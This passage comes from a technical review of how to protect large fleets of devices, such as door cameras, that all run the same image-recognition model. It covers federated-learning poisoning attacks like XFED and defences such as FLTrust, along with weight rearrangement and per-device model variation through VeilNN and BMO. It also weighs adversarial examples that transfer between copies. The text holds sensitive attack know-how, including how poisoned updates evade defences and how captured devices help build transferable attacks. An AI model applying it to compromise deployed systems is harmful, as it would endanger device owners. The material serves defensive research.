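| Multi-Krum (averages several contributions chosen by Krum) | 94.6% | 12.5 | 7.7 |
| FoolsGold | 94.8% | 36.1 | 2.5 |
| FLAME | 93.3% | 79.2 | 11.3 |
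| FLTrust | 95.5% | 7.4 | 7.4 |

Two attacks that use fake participants, MPAF and PoisonedFL, also ruined the shared model under plain averaging, but each lowered its accuracy by less than four points under FLAME. XFED did far more damage under FLAME, apparently because FLAME removes outliers and XFED's contributions are not outliers.

FLTrust was the most reliable defence, but it requires the server to have trusted examples, 100 in these tests. Mouri and colleagues object that federated learning is supposed to keep users' data off the server. A camera maker could avoid this problem by photographing its own employees at its own doors. The trusted examples also have to be balanced. On a dataset of shopping habits, accuracy fell from 73.9 to 61.9 percent when they heavily overrepresented some classes. FLTrust also does not reliably stop backdoors, as DOPA showed.

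XFED works without communication between the malicious devices, but it still needs many of them. It began to break several defences, including FLAME, when five of 100 participants were malicious. In a larger simulation, with 50,000 participants, 10,000 of them infected, and 500 picked per round, it lowered accuracy by 68 points under FLAME but only 1.8 under FLTrust. A single device running XFED would have little effect in such a system, because the attack relies on modest contributions from many devices, and the server would average that device's contribution with 499 others.

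Mouri and colleagues say their results contradict the view that plain averaging is safe in practice. The disagreement is mostly about how many devices an attacker can infect. Results with 20 percent of participants malicious don't refute a claim about 0.01 percent, and infecting 200,000 phones out of a million remains difficult even if the phones never have to communicate. But a flaw in a popular app could let one piece of software infect a large share of a fleet at once, and the attacker then wouldn't have to buy phones one by one. Mouri and colleagues also didn't test a size cap on its own, which is the low-overhead defence that Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend.

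### Comparing the attackers

| Attacker | Access | Knowledge | Cost | Visibility | Defence that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader of one device | One model, no part in training | Everything about exact copies, little about how others differ | One device | None until the attacker delivers something | Signed updates against changed weights; differences between models against altered inputs |
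| Reader of several devices | Several models, no part in training | The common weights and how much devices vary | Several devices, wasted if all are identical | None until the attacker delivers something | The same, but the differences must survive comparison of several copies |
| One participant in training | One device's contributions | Its own data and the versions it receives | One device and control of its software | One contribution, which may stand out | A cap on the size of contributions |
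| Several coordinated participants | Many contributions | An estimate of the normal range | Many devices and a link between them | Similar contributions and traffic between devices | Keeping the malicious share small; checks against trusted data |
| Fake participants | Many identities on few machines | The versions the server sends them | Low if the server checks little | Failed checks and similar contributions | Attestation and separate credentials for each device |
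| Participant who overhears others | One or a few contributions, plus other devices' traffic | The normal range, from real contributions | Few devices and a way to read the traffic | Listening leaves no trace, and the contribution looks normal | Encrypted connections |
| Infected devices acting alone | Many contributions | Each device's own data and the versions it receives | Infecting many devices | No traffic between devices, but accuracy falls | Preventing mass infection; checks against trusted data |

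## Making each device's model different

One captured camera helps an attacker target the other 99,999 because they all run the same detector. If every camera's detector made different mistakes, an altered picture or a weight change developed on one camera would often fail on another. The maker could then accept that someone will eventually read the model on one camera, and limit how useful that model is for attacking the rest.

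Song, Yan and Tan (2019) were early to argue for giving each car's driver-assistance system different models. In *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, they call the identical factory model a single point of failure and propose that each car train its own models after it leaves the factory. While its computer is idle, the car makes random changes to the factory model's weights and retrains the resulting models. It then runs several of them on each picture, takes a majority vote, and treats strong disagreement as a sign of an attack. Of the adversarial examples built on the factory model, 7 to 17 percent still fooled a new model.

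Devices with different weights can still make the same mistakes. A maker can rearrange a network's weights so that each camera holds a different file but they all give the same answers. This hinders some attacks but has no effect on others.

### Rearranged weights, same answers

Oesch and colleagues write out the rearrangement for two consecutive layers. The first computes

h = ReLU(Wx + b),

where x is the input and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The next computes z = Vh + c. W and V are matrices of weights, and b and c are constants that the network also learns in training. Let P be a matrix that reorders the neurons (the units in the first layer), and D a matrix that multiplies each neuron's value by some positive number. The device can then store

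W′ = DPW, b′ = DPb, V′ = VPᵀD⁻¹

in place of W, b and V. The new V′ undoes both changes, because Pᵀ restores the old order and D⁻¹ divides by the same numbers, so z stays the same.

Here is an example with two neurons, no constants and a single input of 3. Each neuron multiplies the input by its incoming weight. The output is the sum of the neurons' results, each multiplied by that neuron's outgoing weight.

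| Arrangement | First neuron (in, out) | Second neuron (in, out) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 5 | 4, −1 | 30 − 12 = 18 |
| Swapped | 4, −1 | 2, 5 | −12 + 30 = 18 |
| Swapped, first neuron scaled by 10 | 40, −0.1 | 2, 5 | −12 + 30 = 18 |

The same trick works throughout a deep network. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) gives the general rule for reordering, in which layer l stores

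PₗWₗPₗ₋₁ᵀ

instead of Wₗ, and only the network's input and final output keep their original order. Ten neurons have 3,628,800 possible orders, so reordering one small layer could give each of the 100,000 cameras a file of its own.

Rearrangement is mainly a defence against physical measurement. Attacks like BarraCUDA combine measurements from many runs of the same computation. If the device rearranges its weights every time it starts, or for every picture, the attacker can no longer combine measurements from different arrangements. The chip maker NXP described this idea in a patent application published in 2024.

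Oesch and colleagues see serious limits to reordering and scaling a model's weights. Reordering moves the weights without hiding them, and scaling by positive numbers leaves their signs unchanged. A camera that rearranges its weights only at startup may keep the same arrangement for months, much longer than BarraCUDA's measurements took. Rearranging them for every picture takes extra computation and storage. Rounding can also make the changed model's outputs differ from the original's, and scaling doesn't work with some common alternatives to ReLU, such as GELU and the sigmoid. It remains open whether reordering or scaling makes a model harder to recover than shuffled or masked arithmetic already does.

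Rearrangement does not protect against adversarial examples. An attacker who copies the rearranged file has a working model, and any picture that fools it will fool every other camera in the fleet.

### Weight changes that miss their target

The effect of an added weight difference depends on how the neurons are arranged. Suppose the attacker's camera has the original arrangement in the table, and the attacker wants to switch off its first neuron. Subtracting 5 from that neuron's outgoing weight changes the output from 18 to −12. On a camera with the swapped arrangement, the same update changes the first neuron's outgoing weight from −1 to −6, and the output becomes −72 + 30 = −42. The update leaves the target neuron's influence unchanged and makes the other neuron's influence six times as strong.

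No work discussed here tests rearranging neurons on a fleet, but people who merge models, for instance by averaging their weights, face a similar problem. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that merging works badly when the models' neurons are in different orders.

*Disrupting Model Merging* (Wei, Yu and Sakuma, 2025) uses this to stop a free-rider from merging a company's published model into their own to acquire its skills cheaply. Its method, PaRaMS, reorders neurons to move the weights as far as possible from those of the public model that both the company and the free-rider started from. It also rescales parts of the attention layers so that the changes cancel out. In one experiment, the published model read house numbers and the free-rider's models covered six other image tasks.

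| Protection | What the free-rider does | Accuracy after merging |
|---|---|---|
| None | Merges directly | 84.13% |
| Rearranged weights | Merges directly | 7.12% |
| Rearranged weights | Realigns the weights first | 80.32% |
| Rearranged weights, with 10% set to zero | Realigns the weights first | 64.35% |

The free-rider realigns the weights by looking for the neuron order that brings them closest to the public starting model. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) describes two tiny networks whose first layers are identical, but one passes on the value of its first neuron and the other passes on the value of its second. A method that matches neurons layer by layer in one direction pairs them wrongly, while one that also considers the outgoing weights pairs them correctly.

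These results probably overstate how much damage a misaligned update would do in a fleet. Merging mixes two whole models whose neurons are in different orders, which ruins both. A small update that changes the wrong neurons may have hardly any effect. A backdoor sent this way would then fail, but an attacker who only wants the detectors to fail could send a larger update.

Realignment is harder for someone attacking a fleet than for Wei and colleagues' free-rider, who holds the protected model and can work on it directly. The single-device attacker can realign their own camera's weights but doesn't know how the weights are ordered in any other camera.

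Attackers may not need to know a camera's order. If the maker sends updates as differences in a common order, each camera has to translate them into its own order before adding them. The camera would also correctly translate a malicious difference that got into this channel. Rearrangement is more useful against changes that bypass the channel, such as flipped bits in memory, and it offers no protection against a complete replacement file.

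### Copies that make different mistakes

To stop altered inputs from transferring, the maker has to change what the networks compute. The obvious way is to train each copy separately. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers*, trained ten image classifiers with the same architecture and data but different random starting conditions. They built adversarial examples on one and tried them on another. (Jiyi Zhang, who led this work, is not the Yuyang Zhang of the cross-node papers.)

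With two of their three attacks, about 6 percent of the examples that fooled the first CIFAR-10 model also fooled the second, and with the third, 27 percent did. But all three attacks make the smallest alteration that works, so the altered examples only barely fool the first model. Hong and colleagues' ten-step attack transferred far better between separately trained networks, so the protection is weaker than the 6 percent figure suggests.

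Each new copy took about 3,800 seconds to train on one GPU, so training 100,000 copies would take one GPU about twelve years. A company with many GPUs could do this for a network that classifies tiny images, but a full-sized detector would need far more computing. The maker would also have to retrain every copy for each new version.

Jiyi Zhang and colleagues therefore propose a method that needs less computation and leaves the trained network unchanged. Each copy adds the scores of a small extra component to the network's own scores for each class. The component's scores depend on secret random patterns that differ from copy to copy. These scores rise and fall steeply as the picture changes, so an attacker who follows the slope of the combined scores ends up exploiting the component instead of the network. The resulting picture usually fails to fool a copy with different patterns.

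This component needs 2 kilobytes per copy and adds 0.4 milliseconds to a computation that takes 3.5 milliseconds. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 96.3 to 94.5 percent. Depending on the attack, between 2.5 and 9.2 percent of adversarial examples also worked on another copy.

But Jiyi Zhang and colleagues assume that attackers can only query their own copy, because protected hardware hides its weights. An attacker who can read the whole model could probably separate the component from the network and attack the network alone. The network is the same in every copy, so the adversarial examples would again work on every device. A defence for captured devices has to build the variation into the weights so that the attacker can't remove it.

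### VeilNN

Yuyang Zhang and colleagues designed VeilNN, published in October 2026, to defend against an attacker who can read everything on one device. It turns one trained network into a different model for each user, without retraining.

1. **Add neurons.** VeilNN inserts groups of neurons, which the paper calls cells, whose effects on the next layer cancel out. For example, two new neurons might compute the same value and have outgoing weights of 0.3 and −0.3. Their weights follow the same distribution as the original ones, so they don't stand out.
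2. **Perturb the weights.** An attacker could look for neurons that cancel exactly and delete them. VeilNN therefore changes the weights slightly. It splits a weight matrix into UΣVᵀ, where Σ lists how strongly the matrix acts in each of several directions, and alters these strengths at random. The network's answers now change a little as well.
3. **Alter the layers.** VeilNN inserts layers that together return their input unchanged, splits one layer into two that run side by side, and joins unrelated layers into one. Splitting layers changed the network's structure the most.

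The extra neurons and altered layers are meant to preserve the network's answers, so on their own they would protect against adversarial examples no better than rearrangement does. They mainly make the original network harder to recover. Most of the protection against adversarial examples has to come from the perturbed weights.

The paper gives a formula for how much protection to expect. The chance that an attack built on one copy works on another is at most κ × cos θ, where κ depends on the task and

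cos θ = tr(Σ₁Σ₂) / √(tr(Σ₁²) × tr(Σ₂²)).

Here Σ₁ and Σ₂ hold the strengths in the two copies, and tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The formula guarantees very little for small perturbations. If neither copy changes any strength by more than 10 percent, cos θ can't fall below about 0.98, so the argument for VeilNN depends on its experiments.

#### What the experiments found

Yuyang Zhang and colleagues used handwritten digits, CIFAR pictures and ImageNet, with four kinds of network: a simple fully connected one, AlexNet, ResNet and a vision transformer. They counted any wrong answer as a success for the attacker. A setting called α controls how strongly VeilNN alters the model, and they recommend values between 0.4 and 0.6. In that range, VeilNN blocked about half of the attacks:

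| Attack | How it works | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | One step along the gradient | 57.71% |
| PGD | Many small steps | 43.74% |
| C&W | Searches for a small but effective alteration | 48.09% |
| HSJA | Only queries the model | 50.75% |
| Ghost | Designed to transfer between models | 45.65% |
| Average | | 49.19% |

This is a real improvement over identical copies. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist altered pictures, blocked nothing in the same comparison because the attacker could study the hardened model too. Still, an attack that works about half the time is a serious threat to a fleet. The share of attacks VeilNN blocked also fell from 56.92 to 35.29 percent as the alterations got larger over the range tested. Retraining the network with different settings blocked fewer attacks, with its share falling from 44.29 to 29.83 percent.

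The results also depended on which model the attacker had. With α at 0.6, the success rates were:

| Model used to build the attack | Model attacked | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The original | A device's altered model | 80.03% |
| One device's altered model | Another device's altered model | 45.51% |
| One device's altered model | The original | 41.61% |

Attacks built on the original network worked against an altered copy almost twice as often as attacks built on a copy worked against the original, even though the distance between the two networks is the same either way. This is probably because all the copies inherit the original's weaknesses, while an attack built on one copy partly exploits quirks that VeilNN gave only to that copy. The maker therefore has to keep the original secret. If it ships the unaltered network in an older product or a public demonstration, it loses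 most of the protection.

Accuracy on ordinary pictures differed from the original's by an average of 3.29 percent in the recommended range. The paper gives the maximum loss as 5 percent in one sentence and 2.5 percent in another, but only the 5 percent limit is consistent with that average.

All these tests used altered inputs. VeilNN would probably also disrupt an added weight difference, since the extra neurons and split layers change the shapes of the matrices, so the difference may not fit. But nobody has measured this, and the maker's own updates would have the same problem.

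### BMO

The companion method, BMO, needs only one calculation for each copy and does not change the architecture. Yuyang Zhang and colleagues treat each row of a weight matrix as an arrow with a length and a direction. BMO adds random noise to the direction and keeps the length. For example, the row (3, 4) has length 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8). If noise changes the direction to (0.8, 0.6), the new row is (4, 3), which still has length 5.

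The idea is that the lengths matter more for ordinary pictures, while the directions shape the decision boundary, which separates inputs that get different answers. Adversarial examples usually lie just across this boundary, so moving it slightly can make them fail. An experiment that added noise to either the lengths or the directions supports this. Noise in the directions blocked 44.98 percent of attacks on average, compared with 12.54 percent for noise in the lengths, but it also reduced accuracy more.

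Some of the noise is more useful than the rest. Perturbing only the largest tenth of the direction values cut the one-step attack's success rate from 100 to 50.96 percent. In a ten-layer network, noise helped much more in the early or late layers than in the middle layers, where it had little effect.

Across four attacks and four kinds of network, BMO blocked 68.68 percent of attacks on average, with an accuracy loss of 1.08 percentage points. The best existing defence in the comparison blocked 22.32 percent. At full strength, BMO's accuracy loss reached 6.55 points.

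The averages for BMO and VeilNN aren't comparable, even though BMO's looks clearly better. The BMO experiments counted an attack as successful only if the model gave the wrong answer the attacker had chosen, which is harder to achieve than just any wrong answer. A door camera with two possible answers has only one wrong answer, so the two goals are the same, and the VeilNN test is closer to what a burglar needs.

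BMO also did less well against APGD, a stronger gradient attack. It blocked between 35 and 62 percent of attacks on colour pictures, depending on the network and the dataset, and up to 90 percent on handwritten digits. Reducing the weights to 16 bits made little difference, but many cameras use 8 bits, which the published tests don't cover.

Yuyang Zhang and colleagues mostly consider alterations too small for people to notice. BMO's protection weakens as alterations grow, but they argue that visible alterations fall outside the usual threat model. That makes sense when a person will check the picture. But a burglar who wears a boldly patterned jacket to fool a security camera doesn't need to hide the pattern, because the camera's owner may not look at the recording until the next day.

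As with VeilNN, an attacker who obtained the original model succeeded much more often. Even at full strength, BMO blocked at most 45.99 percent of attacks built on the original, compared with 89.33 percent of those built on another device's copy.

### The price of 100,000 different models

Researchers have also trained groups of models to have different gradients, predictions or internal features. These ensemble-diversity methods are usually meant to improve an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions on each picture are combined. Oesch and colleagues point out that each device in a fleet runs only one model. An attack that fools one model in three may fail against the ensemble, but in a fleet it would fool a third of the cameras.

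These methods are also hard to extend to a large fleet, because they compare every model with every other during training. Six models make 15 pairs, but 100,000 make about five billion. Jiyi Zhang and colleagues cite experiments with two and six models. A maker could spread six variants over 100,000 cameras, but anyone who captured one camera would have an exact copy of the model on about 16,700 others.

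BMO and VeilNN avoid the extra training, but the maker still has to check the results. Even if accuracy falls by only one percentage point on average, a few copies may become much worse. If the noise made one copy in a thousand miss people in wheelchairs, 100 households would have a faulty camera. To find those cameras, the maker would have to test every copy on a wide range of pictures. Song and colleagues have each car test its new models against the manufacturer's accuracy requirement. This saves the manufacturer the work, but it only finds problems that show up on the test pictures.

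Updates also become more complicated. The maker has to either prepare a separate update for each camera or send every camera the new original and let it make its own variant. Sending the original would take less work, but an attacker who controlled one camera could get the original they want by intercepting it before the camera alters it. So the maker should probably create the variants on its own servers, and sign and record a different file for every camera.

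A maker could also keep a few spare models and switch the whole fleet to one of them after an attack. In *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025) study this with sets of models, mainly decision trees and linear models, that are almost equally accurate but rely on different features. When an attack defeats the model in use, another in the set often still gives the right answer, and switching requires no retraining. A few spares need much less testing than 100,000 variants, but switching helps only after someone has noticed the attack.

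In an experiment with criminal-justice records, the same study found that more diverse sets of models resisted attacks better but also let an attacker reconstruct the training data more accurately. This disadvantage also applies to varied fleets, because each further model that an attacker sees gives them another view of the training data. A company that trained its detector on private pictures would have to weigh this risk too.

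### Success by number of captured devices

Varying the models also gives an attacker a reason to capture more than one camera, which a fleet of exact copies doesn't. An attacker with several differing copies can try to recover the original by averaging them, as with ordinary local differences. BMO may be especially exposed because its copies all have the same architecture and keep the original lengths, so the attacker would only have to average the directions. VeilNN alters layers partly to prevent such comparisons. The BMO paper assumes that a "strong attacker" who collects many copies fully learns the original's decision boundary. Neither paper reports how many copies that would take.

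Instead of recovering the original model, the attacker can build altered pictures on one copy and test them on another. Even two cameras could help a good deal, because pictures that exploit one copy's quirks would tend to fail on the second camera, and the attacker could discard them. The remaining pictures are more likely to exploit weaknesses inherited from the original, which the whole fleet shares. VeilNN's 45.51 percent success rate was measured without this selection.

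Oesch and colleagues propose testing model variation across the whole fleet. The tester extracts models from one or more captured devices, uses them to build attacks, and tries the attacks on other devices. The tester then repeats this with more captured devices and reports the success rate for each number of captured devices. The researchers add that every device still needs reasonable protection, because variation does not stop an attack tailored to the captured device.

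*Adaptive Attractors* (Zhang, Fang and Chang, 2023) measured the success rate of an attacker who combines the outputs of several copies to decide how to change a picture. Against the older method, which adds a component with fixed weight to each copy, the success rate rose gradually and linearly with the number of copies, and would eventually reach 100 percent with enough of them.

They then let the component's weight depend on the picture. The weight is high when the network can barely decide between two classes or is very sure, and low in between. With this change, the attack's success rate levelled off at about 15 percent, even with 40 copies. Accuracy was 95.1 percent, slightly better than with the fixed weight. They could run a second attack on CIFAR-10 with at most ten copies. Its success rate rose slowly, and they couldn't tell whether it would level off.

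A single figure for one captured device would not have shown the difference between these two methods. On CIFAR-10, one of the attacks tested carried over from one copy to another 2.5 percent of the time with either method, but the newer method holds up far better against someone who buys 40 cameras.

Such a curve is only as informative as the attack used to produce it. The 15 percent comes from an attacker who treats the network and its added component as one model. An attacker who opened the file and separated the two might need only one copy, in which case the curve would start high and stay there. Tests of VeilNN and BMO should likewise include an attacker who knows the method and tries to average the noise away. They should also measure added weight differences separately from altered inputs, since a fleet of merely rearranged copies could resist the first and fail completely against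 the second.
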